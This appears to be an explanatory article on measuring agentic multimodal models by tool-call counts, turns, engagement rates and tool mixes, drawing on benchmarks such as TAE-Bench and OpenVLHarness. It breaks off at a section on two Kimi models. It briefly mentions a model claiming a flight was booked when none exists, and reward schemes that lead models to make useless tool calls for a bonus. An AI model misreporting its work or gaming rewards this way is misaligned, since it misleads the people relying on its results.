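# Tool calls, turns and first-answer timing as ways to compare agentic multimodal models

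## How a run is recorded and what is counted

An agentic multimodal model takes in images or other media as well as text and can call external tools before it answers. To name the city in a street photograph, an ordinary vision-language model looks at the image once and answers, while an agentic one can first enlarge a shop sign, run text recognition on it and search the web for the shop's name. Researchers usually compare such models by accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. The log of each attempt also records how many tools the model called, which ones, over how many steps, and when it first gave an answer. Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in all of these.

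Deciding what counts as an entry in a log is harder than counting the entries, because studies follow different rules and use the same words for different things.

### The loop

*OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for building multimodal search agents, uses a typical set-up in which the model receives an image and a question, then alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it answers. A program sends the model the question, the image and a list of tools, with a description of the arguments each tool takes. If the model's output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and has the model generate again with the longer conversation as input. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for programmers, the loop ends when the model produces text of the expected type with no tool call in it.

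*M³Searcher* (2026) writes the history of a run as a sequence of triples (αₜ, Cₜ, Iₜ), where αₜ is the model's reasoning at step t, Cₜ is the tool call and Iₜ is the tool's response. Nearly all statistics about tool use are counts over part of this sequence.

Tools can also return images, such as crops, which the model can inspect and pass on to another tool, so it needs a way to refer to each one. The log template in *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (2026) numbers the original images first, then gives each image that a tool returns the next number.

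### The tools and the harness

Most systems offer some version of the same tools.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Crop or zoom | An image and a rectangle | The region as a new image |
| Text recognition (OCR) | An image | The text in it, sometimes with positions |
| Object detection (also "grounding") | An image and a phrase such as "street sign" | Boxes around the matches |
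| Image search | An image | Similar pictures and the pages that carry them |
| Text search | A query | Results or a summary, with web addresses |
| Page visit | A web address, often with a goal | The page's text or the relevant part |
| Code | A program, or a description of one | Printed output and files |

Tools with the same name can do quite different amounts of work. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a code tool that takes an objective in plain language, and a fresh session of the same model then writes the program. In TAE-Bench, the benchmark from *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the model has to write the Python itself and submit it with the call. Each counts as one code call. The hidden session in *OpenVLHarness* uses tokens but adds no further call to the log.

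The harness is the software that surrounds the model. It offers the tools, runs the calls, returns the results and enforces the limits. Anthropic gives a similar definition for evaluation work and adds that the harness records all the steps. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, a model can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

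Harness designers make choices that later look like model behaviour. Zhou and colleagues instruct their models to make at most one tool call per generation, whereas the TAE-Bench harness accepts several. A model that tends to issue calls in groups could do so in TAE-Bench but would have to issue them one at a time under Zhou and colleagues' instructions.

### One log, counted

An invented example makes the definitions concrete. The task is to name the city in a street photograph.

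| Turn | What the model generates | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two crops, one of a shop sign and one of a bus stop | Two enlarged images |
| 2 | A text-recognition call on the shop sign | An error |
| 3 | The words "probably Lyon", one text search and one image search | Two sets of results |
| 4 | A visit to one of the pages found | The page's text |
| 5 | A submission of the answer "Lyon" | Confirmation; the attempt closes |

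The whole table shows one *run*, which is one attempt by one model at one task, including everything the model wrote, called and received. Papers also call a run a trajectory, rollout or episode. A *turn* is one generation by the model and may contain zero, one or several tool calls. This run has five turns.

A *tool call* is one request by the model to one tool, whether or not it succeeds. This run has six: two in turn 1, one in turn 2, two in turn 3 and one in turn 4. Many harnesses also use a tool for the submission in turn 5, which brings the total to seven. One call, to the text-recognition tool, failed. If it had run normally and returned an empty string, most logs would show no failure, although the call would have given the model just as little information about the sign.

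The first stated answer, meaning the first candidate anywhere in the model's visible text, comes at turn 3. The first submitted answer, meaning the first one sent through the channel that the harness treats as final, comes at turn 5. The model wrote "probably Lyon" in the same generation as the two searches, so it had not yet seen the results of either. Other ways of timing an early answer may give different times.

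The terms "turn" and "step" are both ambiguous. In a second guide with the same title, OpenAI treats a whole run of its software as one turn of the application, so the Lyon log would be a single turn. In its session documentation, OpenAI defines a turn as a cycle of work that begins when a message reaches an idle session, which could also cover all five generations. TAE-Bench reports the average number of tool calls in a results column headed "Steps" and calls a generation a "round".

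### How a run ends

The Lyon run ended with an answer. Runs can also end in a refusal, an exhausted budget or a crash, and accuracy alone often doesn't show which of these occurred.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the GPT models decline some benchmark questions that ask who a person in a photograph is, because of their privacy rules, even when the person is a public figure. The judge marks a refusal as incorrect, so part of those models' shortfall on such benchmarks reflects policy rather than their ability to see or search.

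A run is exhausted when it reaches its *budget*, the maximum number of turns or tool calls allowed, without an answer. Zhou and colleagues allow fifteen tool-calling iterations per question and score an exhausted run as wrong. They also score a run as wrong if it fails after three retries of the connection to the model, although the model's reasoning did not cause the crash. OpenAI's software for building agents raises an error when a run passes its maximum number of turns and leaves the programmer to handle it. In *ViBES* (2026), a system that gathers evidence from a collection of images and texts, each tool has its own budget and becomes unavailable once the model has used up that budget. When the model has used up the total budget as well, the system forces an answer. A study that used this method would report no exhausted runs, but some of its answers would be forced guesses.

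Liu and colleagues keep more of these distinctions. They set a tool-call budget and a time limit for each task, and they record timeouts, overflowing context, truncated outputs and missing submissions separately from infrastructure faults. These distinctions matter at least as much for tool-use statistics as for accuracy. When a run exhausts its budget, its call count is only a lower bound on the number of calls the model would have made. A crashed run can look efficient because it ended early. Liu and colleagues do not enter missing records as zeros, because a run with a missing log may still have included calls.

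### The two main studies

TAE-Bench and *OpenVLHarness* supply much of the recent evidence on how models differ in tool use. They were built for different purposes.

For TAE-Bench, Liu and colleagues ran 27 models from eleven companies on 191 tasks and selected one run per model for each task. These 5,157 runs contain 194,357 tool calls and 165,033 turns. The selection rule does not favour the best-scoring attempt. All models worked in the same harness, the open-source coding agent opencode with its own tools switched off, and had the same catalogue of 27 tools for files, documents, images, audio, computation and the web. The two web tools were available only on tasks that needed network access. A deterministic checker marks each run right or wrong, with no partial credit. Liu and colleagues also mapped the relevant evidence for every task, using three people's independent solutions, to judge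 individual calls as well as final answers.

There are 148 *routine* tasks, in which the model applies stated rules or standard procedures, such as applying a reimbursement policy to a pile of receipts. The other 43 are *strategic*, meaning that at least one required result depends on weighing rival explanations, on building a solution under interacting constraints, or on something the task leaves unstated, such as the holiday calendar behind the hours in a spreadsheet. Liu and colleagues took 33 of the 43 strategic tasks from existing benchmarks, but only 52 of the 148 routine ones, so a gap between the groups may partly come from who wrote the tasks.

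TAE-Bench runs each model only once per task, so a model's habits on a given task can't be separated from chance, and only patterns over many tasks are reliable evidence. Although the benchmark is multimodal, only 75 of its 191 tasks supply ordinary image files. The rest rely on documents, spreadsheets, audio, code and other material, so the benchmark is closer to a test of office and technical work than of looking at pictures.

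*OpenVLHarness* is mainly about a piece of software, a harness that Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and Apple built to make models more accurate on visual questions. They tested it with eight models on 22 existing benchmarks. Their analysis of the logs covers five of those models: Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, two open models that differ in size, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It includes all of these models' runs used for the main results, about 123,000 runs with 224,000 tool calls. The harness has nine tools: the seven kinds in the table above, one that estimates depth, and one that works out how a camera moved between pictures. The same models also answered the questions without tools, so each run can be compared with one that used no tools.

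Five benchmarks test counting and locating objects, six test web search and research, six contain general questions about images (several designed to provoke hallucination), and five test spatial reasoning. The benchmarks range in size from 171 to 4,938 questions, so the questions are spread unevenly across these types of task. In the full sets, counting and locating make up 39 percent of the 26,229 questions and web research only 12 percent. An average over all questions therefore gives heavy weight to counting and locating objects, and the breakdowns by type of task are usually the better guide.

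Runs also differ in length. Dividing calls by runs gives an average of about 38 calls per run in TAE-Bench and fewer than two in *OpenVLHarness*. Because TAE-Bench covers long projects and *OpenVLHarness* covers mostly quick look-ups, their findings about a model's behavior may conflict and still both be right.

### Where the counting rules part ways

The Lyon run could not have taken place exactly as written in either study, because TAE-Bench has no search by image and *OpenVLHarness* does not allow two calls in one turn. Each study's counting rules can still be applied to the same six pieces of tool use.

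| | TAE-Bench | *OpenVLHarness* |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls | Counted | Counted |
| Final answer | A separate submission tool, left out of the count | Plain text, so no call |
| Length of a run | Generations, including those without a call | Messages in the transcript |
| Budget | Tool calls including the submission, and elapsed time | Fifteen tool-calling iterations |
| The Lyon run | 6 calls, 5 turns | 6 calls, 7 turns, about 22 messages |

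Zhou and colleagues report the length of a run in messages, which they call "transcript turns". The count includes each "Environment Update", an automatic note that the harness adds at the start and after every tool call to list the images, data and web pages now available to the model. The averages for the three GPT-6 models fit a formula of four messages plus three for each call. The four are presumably the instructions, the question, the first update and the answer, while each call adds a request, a result and another update. GPT-6 Astra, with 1.80 calls per question, should then average 9.4 messages, which matches the published figure. If a turn is instead defined as one generation, the same model averages about 2.8 turns. The two Qwen models have more messages than the formula predicts (14.3 instead of 11.8 for the larger one), so it can't be used to convert their message counts to generations.

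TAE-Bench's limit on calls includes the submission, but its published call counts leave it out. With a budget of six calls, the model in the Lyon run would have had the right answer after the page visit but no call left to submit it. The published counts do include calls that the harness rejects before they reach any tool.

Whether failed calls are counted makes little difference in *OpenVLHarness*, where fewer than 1 percent of any model's calls return an error. Counting the submission as a call matters more when runs are short. One extra call raises a count of 38 by under 3 percent, but it raises an average below two by more than half. In *M³Searcher* the last tool call is always a request to a separate answering model, whose reply becomes the final answer. Including that call would make the model's count much higher than that of a similar model in *OpenVLHarness*, only because of how it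 delivers its answer.

Which runs are averaged can change a figure more than any of this. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B makes 1.43 calls per question over all questions, and 2.00 over only those where it called at least one tool. Liu and colleagues include failed runs in their general averages. To compare models on equal work, they use only *jointly solved tasks*, which all the models under comparison answered correctly. Failed runs in TAE-Bench are longer than successful ones for every model, so a weak model's general average is higher partly because it fails more often.

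## How many tool calls a model makes, and how often it makes none

A model that makes two tool calls on every task averages two calls per task, and so does a model that makes none on half of the tasks and four on each of the others. "Number of tool calls" can refer to any of several statistics, and models that match on one can differ on the rest.

Suppose a model attempts N tasks, makes at least one tool call on M of them, and makes C calls in total. Of the C calls, R exactly repeat an earlier call in the same run, and F fail.

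| Statistic | Formula | Example: 0, 0, 2 and 6 calls on four tasks, with one repeat and two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | C / N | 8 / 4 = 2 |
| Engagement rate | M / N | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Calls per engaged task | C / M | 8 / 2 = 4 |
| Repeat rate | R / C | 1 / 8 = 12.5% |
| Failure rate | F / C | 2 / 8 = 25% |

Multiplying the engagement rate by the calls per engaged task cancels M and leaves the calls per task:

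(M / N) × (C / M) = C / N

In the example, the model uses tools on 50% of tasks and averages 4 calls on those tasks, so it averages 50% × 4 = 2 calls per task overall. When one model makes more calls per task than another, it may be using tools on more tasks or making more calls on the tasks where it uses them.

Studies define repeated calls differently. Zhou and colleagues count a call as a repeat if it matches an earlier call in the run byte for byte. Liu and colleagues put the tool name and arguments into a standard form before comparing them, and they compare a call only with earlier calls that succeeded. If the model in the Lyon run had responded to the text-recognition error by sending the same request again, only the first rule would have counted a repeat. Neither rule would count a second crop as a repeat if its rectangle had moved by one pixel.

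Some useless calls are neither repeats nor failures. *ToolVision* (2026), a method for training models to use visual tools, lists redisplaying an unmodified image and needlessly rotating or flipping one. A model can therefore have low repeat and failure rates and still make many useless calls.

### Five models on short visual questions

The table gives Zhou and colleagues' figures for the five models in their log analysis. The last column is each model's average score over the 22 benchmarks when it had the tools.

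| Model | Calls per question | Questions with no call | Calls per engaged question | Repeats | Failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.43 | 28.9% | 2.00 | 1.92% | 0.59% | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.59 | 6.2% | 2.76 | 0.54% | 0.59% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 25.3% | 1.67 | 0.38% | 0.30% | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.07 | 4.8% | 2.18 | 1.95% | 0.59% | 64.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.80 | 2.6% | 1.84 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 70.2 |

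Within each family, larger models use a tool on a larger share of questions. The share rises from 71 to 94 percent between the two Qwen models, and from 75 to 95 to 97 percent across Luna, Sol and Astra. The pattern covers only two families, and the order of the GPT models by size comes from Zhou and colleagues' description. All five models use a tool on nearly every question about counting or locating objects, and most of the smaller models' zero-call questions come from spatial reasoning and general questions about images, so a benchmark with fewer counting questions would make the smaller models look less inclined to use tools.

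The models' ranking by number of calls differs from their ranking by accuracy. Luna makes the fewest calls per question but scores higher than both Qwen models, while Qwen3-VL-32B makes the most and ranks fourth in accuracy. A model's average calls per question is its engagement rate, the share of questions on which it uses tools, multiplied by its average number of calls on those questions. The larger Qwen model makes 81 percent more calls per question than the smaller one because its engagement rate is about a third higher and it makes 38 percent more calls on each engaged question. Astra uses tools on slightly more questions than Sol but makes fewer calls on each, so its average is lower.

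Luna and Qwen3-VL-8B have similar engagement rates and call volumes, yet Luna scores 11 points higher. The gap is nearly the same size when neither model has tools, with Luna at 45.8 and Qwen3-VL-8B at 34.2.

How often a model repeats a call doesn't follow its accuracy either. Sol repeats calls about as often as Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest of the five models. Sol made nearly a thousand exact repeats in roughly 49,000 calls, while Astra made only a handful in about 43,000.

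### Longer tasks

On the long tasks of TAE-Bench, models with the same accuracy differ far more in how many tool calls they make. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each solve 28 of the 43 strategic tasks, or 65.1 percent. Liu and colleagues report an average of 26.2 calls per task for Astra and 62.4 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. These averages include failed runs, but both models failed 15 tasks, so the gap can't come from one of them failing more often. However, they may not have solved the same 28 tasks. The gap is even larger between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which each solve 41.9 percent of the strategic tasks but average 22.6 and 92.7 calls.

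Three GPT models, Luna, Sol and Astra, appear in both studies. Luna makes the fewest calls of the three on Zhou and colleagues' short questions but the most on TAE-Bench, where it makes 39.6 calls per strategic task, compared with 28.4 for Sol and 26.2 for Astra. The order is the same on TAE-Bench's routine tasks.

Two features of TAE-Bench probably explain much of the reversal. A model can open the task files only by calling a tool, so it can hardly avoid using tools, and Luna's low engagement rate no longer lowers its average. Luna also fails 79 percent of the strategic tasks, and failed runs are longer. A label such as "light tool user" describes a model on one kind of task and may not apply to it on another.

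The relation between model size and number of calls changes too. Liu and colleagues compared successful runs from nine models with published parameter counts. After adjusting for which tasks each model had solved, they found that larger models made fewer calls (a correlation of −0.72), whereas in the Qwen pair the larger model made more. Nine models from a few companies are a small sample, but the contrast makes sense if more capable models use tools on more of the short questions and take fewer unnecessary steps on the long ones.

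Errors and repetition explain little of the difference in call counts between the pairs of models that Liu and colleagues examined. On tasks that both models solved, MiMo-V2.6-Pro makes 4.6 fewer calls than MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and fewer repeats and errors account for only 7.7 percent of that difference. Between Qwen3.8-Max and Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 the difference is 9.1 calls, and repeats and errors account for 0.9 percent of it. Most of the extra calls ran without errors and did something new, but brought no evidence that the benchmark could credit.

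### Persistence or efficiency

High counts and low counts both have a flattering interpretation. Many calls may show persistence, and few calls may show efficiency.

The argument for persistence is that the evidence in a hard task may lie in a corner of a photograph or on the fourth web page, and a model that stops after one look will miss it. All 27 models in TAE-Bench make more calls on strategic tasks than on routine ones, as we would expect if they make extra calls because a task is harder. Sometimes the more accurate model in a family also makes more calls. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 60.5 percent of the strategic tasks with 34.2 calls on average, and Sonnet 5.5 solves 41.9 percent with 22.6. By this argument, Kimi-K3.1-Pro matched Astra because it kept making calls.

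The case for efficiency is that reaching the same result with fewer calls is better, because every call takes time, costs money and can introduce an error. Astra's tie with Kimi-K3.1-Pro fits this view too, as do most comparisons within companies. Liu and colleagues compared 22 pairs of models from the same family that differed in accuracy by at least five points. In 19 pairs, the more accurate model used fewer calls on the tasks both models solved. The pairs overlap, so these 19 results aren't independent.

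Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, a 2025 benchmark of 1,204 tasks with images, requires models to crop, edit or enhance pictures and allows at most 20 calls per run. OpenAI's o3 made 16,116 calls in total and its GPT-5 made 10,212, or about 13 and 8 per task if the totals cover the whole benchmark. GPT-5 still passed more tasks, 17.0 percent compared with 13.7 percent for o3. People who solved the tasks as a reference typically needed fewer than five calls.

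The error analysis suggests that the gap may come from weak visual perception rather than inefficient tool use. Scale Labs attributes 70 to 82 percent of failures to mistakes in visual perception. A model that misreads a crop may crop again, so weak perception could cause both the extra calls and the lower score. If so, limiting o3 to fewer calls would not make it better at reading images. Newer models have since reached 44.8 percent on the leaderboard, but it does not list their call totals.

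*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from scientific tasks, about 65 percent of which include images. Qwen3-VL-8B averages 16.55 calls and solves 23.4 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5 averages 3.41 calls and solves 41.3 percent. Interpreting more calls as persistence fits these results poorly, because Shen and colleagues found that weaker models often fell into loops, calling similar tools again without getting closer to an answer. Across 6,617 errors, models responded to the error message at all at a median rate of 32.9 percent.

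Even so, the overall correlation between calls and success in that study was only −0.18, which would account for about 3 percent of the variation. Using GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B as the example makes the relationship look much stronger than it is. Qwen3-VL-8B looped on multi-step scientific problems in an environment of 1,780 specialised tools, but with Zhou and colleagues' tools it averages 1.43 calls and repeats fewer than 2 percent of them, so looping isn't a fixed trait of the model.

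A low call count isn't a reliable sign of skill either, because a model can make few calls by stopping too early. On TAE-Bench's strategic tasks, Gemini-4-Argon makes the fewest calls of all 27 models, 21.2 on average, and solves 39.5 percent of the tasks. Astra averages five more calls and solves 65.1 percent.

A model can also make few calls because each call does more. On one TAE-Bench task, Astra wrote a single Python program that encoded the problem, solved it and saved the result, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro spread the same work over eight calls and added checks. Both answers were correct. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much work the models did, since it also depends on how they divided that work.

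Astra can fairly be called more efficient than Kimi-K3.1-Pro in tool calls, since it reached the same score with fewer than half as many. The averages don't show whether Kimi-K3.1-Pro needed its extra calls. It might have solved just as many tasks after 26 calls, in which case the rest were wasted, or its score might have dropped sharply without them.

### When the need for a call is known

Much of this ambiguity comes from not knowing which tasks required a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that varies whether tasks require a tool. Its design can be applied to images, but its numbers don't transfer directly because it covers text-only language models.

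Each kind of task in When2Tool comes in easy, medium and hard versions. An easy question might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented place, with the answer found only in documents that a tool can search. When Sun and colleagues made all six models answer without tools, the models solved an average of 69.4 percent of the easy tasks, 54.4 percent of the medium ones and 15.5 percent of the hard ones.

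If a task counts as needing a tool when the model fails without one, the engagement rate splits into parts that have a clear meaning. Let q be the share of tasks that need a tool, h the share of those on which the model calls one, and o the share of the remaining tasks on which it calls one anyway. Then:

engagement rate = q × h + (1 − q) × o

Suppose half of the tasks need a tool. A model that calls one on exactly those tasks has an engagement rate of 50 percent, but so does a model that calls one only on the other half and so gets every decision wrong. A good model has a high h and a low o, and the overall rate does not show either value.

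Whether a tool call is needed depends on the model as well as the task. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Sun and colleagues present both as overuse. This is convincing for Llama-3.3-70B, which solves about 75 percent of the easy tasks without tools but still averages nearly two calls per task. Qwen3-1.7B solves only 37 percent of them without tools, so many of its calls were probably justified.

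Cutting the number of calls had equally mixed effects. Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. On the 2,250 single-step tasks, Qwen3-14B's calls fell from 2,211 to 1,020 and its accuracy dropped from 93.7 to 77.3 percent. Llama-3.3-70B's calls fell from 4,377 to 3,431 and its accuracy rose by a point. One sentence in a prompt can therefore halve a model's call volume, and only the accuracy figures show that Qwen dropped calls it needed while Llama dropped mostly unnecessary ones.

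The models' internal activations indicated whether they needed a tool better than their behaviour did. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, recorded just before the model began to write, to predict whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. They then used its prediction to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, which said either that it needed a tool or that it could solve the task directly.

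On tasks that chain three steps together, calling tools where the classifier predicted a need reduced one model's calls and increased the other's. At the best setting for each model, Qwen3-4B went from 1,719 calls to 437 on 450 tasks, and its accuracy rose from 82.1 to 85.3 percent. Llama-3.3-70B went from 985 calls to 1,789, and its accuracy rose from 62.4 to 80.3 percent. Qwen3-4B had been calling tools too often, and Llama-3.3-70B not often enough.

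Training can produce either error. According to *ToolVision*, a model rewarded only for correct answers learns to treat each call as a risk, since it may write bad code, the code may fail when run, or it may misread the result. If every correct run that uses a tool gets the same bonus, the model learns to use tools even when they return nothing useful. Two models that perceive images equally well could have very different engagement rates because their developers chose different rewards.

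### Runs without any calls

A model may make no tool calls because it can see the answer well enough, because it guesses, or because it does not detect that it needs help. Even a correct answer can come from any of these, since a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

Zhou and colleagues took the questions where a model had tools but used none, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions when it had no tools. With tools available, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower for four of the models and 1.8 points higher for Astra, though Astra's result covers only 614 questions. Merely having tools available makes little difference. The comparison can't show whether a call would have helped.

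Among these five models, those that score higher without tools mostly skip them less often. Astra has the highest average score without tools, 60.3, and skips them on 2.6 percent of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B has the lowest, 34.2, and skips them on 28.9 percent. Luna is a partial exception, with a middling score and a high share of zero-call runs. If most zero-call runs came from models that could already see the answer, the higher-scoring models should skip tools more often. At least for Qwen3-VL-8B, that explanation is unlikely to account for most of the skipped calls.

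Qwen3-VL-8B's failures are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues used another model, Kimi K3, to diagnose 9,893 of its failed runs, and Kimi K3's labels matched human ones on 92 percent of a sample of 100. In web search and research, Kimi K3 labeled a missing tool call as the main cause of 49 percent of the failures. These failures aren't limited to runs with no calls, because a model can make one search and omit the second. The engagement rate would count that run as engaged, so it understates how often models omit calls.

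Models that skipped tools on *VisualToolBench* are even less likely to have done so because they found the tasks easy. Scale Labs kept a task only if at least two of three leading models had failed it, and 11 of the 16 models originally tested passed fewer than 10 percent. The share of tasks on which a model used tools ranged from 99.5 percent for GPT-5 in its "thinking" setting to below 20 percent for some models. Using tools more often might not have helped those models, however. When Scale Labs removed the tools, GPT-5's performance fell by 11 to 14 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7 percent.

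Requiring tool calls is a more direct way to find out whether the missing ones mattered. On the three-step tasks in When2Tool, Sun and colleagues told models that tool use was mandatory. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 62.4 to 77.8 percent, so it had needed some of the calls it was omitting. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 82.1 to 76.1 percent. Detecting guesses requires a different check, such as asking the question several times without tools. An answer that changes between attempts was probably a guess, although a model can also make the same wrong guess every time.

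A model that intends to use a tool can still have a count of zero. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it described its intention to call one but never produced a valid request. No calls were logged on any of the 2,250 single-step tasks, and accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent. The problem is easy to see in the transcripts, but the engagement rate doesn't distinguish this model from one that never tried to call a tool.

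## Which tools a model chooses

Two models can solve the same tasks with about the same number of calls and still use a different mix of tools. On 93 TAE-Bench tasks that six models all solved, Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 24.4 calls per task and Qwen3.8-Max averaged 23.6. Code made up 34 percent of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's calls on an average task and 49 percent of Qwen3.8-Max's.

Models can also make different numbers of calls while choosing tools in similar proportions. On 91 tasks that both solved, Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 6.31 calls to the document tool and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.08. Haiku also made more calls overall, averaging 20.76 compared with 14.46 for Opus. The document tool therefore accounted for similar shares of their calls, about 30 percent for Haiku and 28 percent for Opus.

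### From counts to shares

A model's *tool mix* is the share of its calls that goes to each type of tool. If a model makes C calls and c of them go to tool k, the share of that tool is:

pₖ = c / C

The shares add up to 1. Dividing by C removes the number of calls and leaves only the choice among tools. So a tool's share can rise even if the model uses it no more than before, because the model uses other tools less.

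Pooling the calls from all runs and averaging each run's tool shares can give very different results. Suppose a model makes two calls on one task, both zooms, and 18 on another, all searches. Zoom's share is 10 percent if the calls are pooled and 50 percent if the two runs' shares are averaged. Zhou and colleagues pool calls, so runs with more calls count for more. Liu and colleagues average over tasks, so every task counts equally. A run with no calls has no tool shares, and *RACE* (2026), a study of multimodal search, calculates the share of visual calls only for runs with at least one call.

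### The distance between two mixes

The Jensen–Shannon distance reduces the difference between two mixes to one number. For mixes P and Q, first take their average, M = (P + Q) / 2. Then measure how far each mix lies from M:

D(P, M) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ)

A tool with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The distance is the square root of the average of the two results:

distance = √( ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M) )

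As an example, take two invented models that use three tools.

| | Zoom | Search | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average, M | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For model A, the sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3), which is 0.351 + 0 − 0.158, or about 0.192. For model B it is −0.200 + 0 + 0.368, or about 0.168. Their average is 0.180, and its square root is about 0.42.

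Identical mixes have a distance of 0, and mixes with no tool in common have a distance of 1. The order of the two models doesn't matter. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies language models from the single words they produce, uses the same measure without the square root, both for these reasons and because the measure still works when one model uses options that the other never does.

In short runs, a small change shifts the distance a lot. A run with three zooms and two code calls is 0.17 away from a run with two zooms and three code calls, although only one call differs.

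### Models from the same company

Liu and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of their 27 models on each task that both models had solved. Every pair had at least 55 such tasks. The 30 pairs from the same company averaged 0.379 and the 321 pairs from different companies averaged 0.446, so models from the same company had more similar tool mixes on average.

To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they shuffled the company labels among the models 5,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. No shuffle gave a gap as large as the real one (p = 0.0002). The gap also remained when they kept only pairs with at least 100 jointly solved tasks, where the averages were 0.357 and 0.442.

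A model's nearest neighbour is the model with the most similar tool mix. Of the 24 models whose company had another model in the study, 14 had a nearest neighbour from their own company. If company labels were assigned at random, the expected share would be 10.8 percent, or between two and three models. The remaining 10 of the 24 were closest to a model from a different company, so tool mix is a poor way to identify who made a model.

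The resemblance is also loose. Two models from the same company are 0.379 apart on a typical task, nearly as far apart as models A and B in the example. Part of that distance is probably noise, since even one model's mix of tools would vary between attempts at the same task.

Liu and colleagues caution that models from one company often share a provider and an adapter, the software that connects a model to the harness. An adapter that handled returned images badly could make all of a company's models zoom less. When they shuffled labels only among models with the same provider and release status (open or closed weights), p was still 0.0002. This makes the provider a less likely explanation, but an adapter that only one company's models use could still contribute.

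On the 48 tasks that the five GPT and five Claude models jointly solved, the GPT models' share of calls for reading files and documents was 9.9 percentage points higher than the Claude models', and their share for code was 14.5 points lower. Because 45 of these tasks are routine, these results are weak evidence of how either group handles strategic problems.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, studied how closely models resemble each other on text-only customer-service tasks. They note that some tool calls aren't evidence of preference, because the task requires them. Every model that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. They treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it on that task, and compared models only on the optional tools. When they included the mandatory tools, three models from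 other companies looked 12.2 points more similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average. TAE-Bench's distances include every call, so required file reading probably makes all the models it tests look more alike than their preferences are.

Yang and colleagues also found that models from the same company used tools more similarly, but this comparison covers only three pairs. The two same-company pairs scored about 87 percent on the study's combined measure, and the pair from different companies scored 81 percent. In another of their results, Moonshot's Kimi-K2, in its thinking mode, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6 percent of optional tool choices, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did (81.0 percent).

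They suggest that Kimi-K2 may have inherited habits from Claude through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). To show that this can happen, they trained a small Qwen model on 200 Claude runs. The Qwen model's agreement with Claude on optional tools rose from 55 to 60 percent, while its agreement with DeepSeek R1 fell from 58 to 41 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off agreed with its thinking version only 79.1 percent of the time, so Kimi-K2's lead of a point or two over Opus 4.1 is weak evidence of distillation.

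### When code does another tool's work

In TAE-Bench, the GPT models use less code than the Claude models. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for an earlier generation. On 209 tasks based on realistic photographs and screenshots, the GPT-5 models called the code interpreter more than any other tool, while Claude and Gemini models called web search most.

The two studies differ in their tools as well as their models and tasks. AgentVista offers web search, page visits, image search and code, but no separate zoom tool, so a model has to write code to enlarge part of an image. Cropping was the most common operation in the code calls of all four models that Su and colleagues examined. A high code share on AgentVista therefore partly reflects how often a model looks closely at images, which it can do on TAE-Bench with a zoom call.

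The most-used tool isn't necessarily the most useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on AgentVista fell only from 17.7 to 17.2 percent, a difference of one task, when Su and colleagues removed search but kept image processing.

Researchers also have to decide how to group calls into types. *DeepEyesV2* (2025), a model that writes code to manipulate images, counts cropping, drawing boxes and numerical analysis as "code execution", while *RACE* treats cropping as a separate type. If the model in the Lyon run had used Python to crop the same shop sign and bus stop, its crop share would have fallen from a third to zero and its code share would have risen from zero to a third.

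Grouping tools into broad types can hide differences between models. On 151 tasks that both models solved, Python made up about 17 percent of GPT-6 Astra's calls and 9 percent of GPT-6.1 Terra's, while shell commands made up 7 and 12 percent. Combined as "code", they make up 24 percent for Astra and 22 percent for Terra, which is almost the same. Merging types can never increase the Jensen–Shannon distance between two models' mixes of tool calls. Liu and colleagues keep all their tools separate, so their distances are at least as large as broader types would give.

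### The two Kimi models

Kimi-K3 and its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, both solved the same 49 TAE-Bench tasks that supply image files. Judging by their tool calls, they examined the images very differently.

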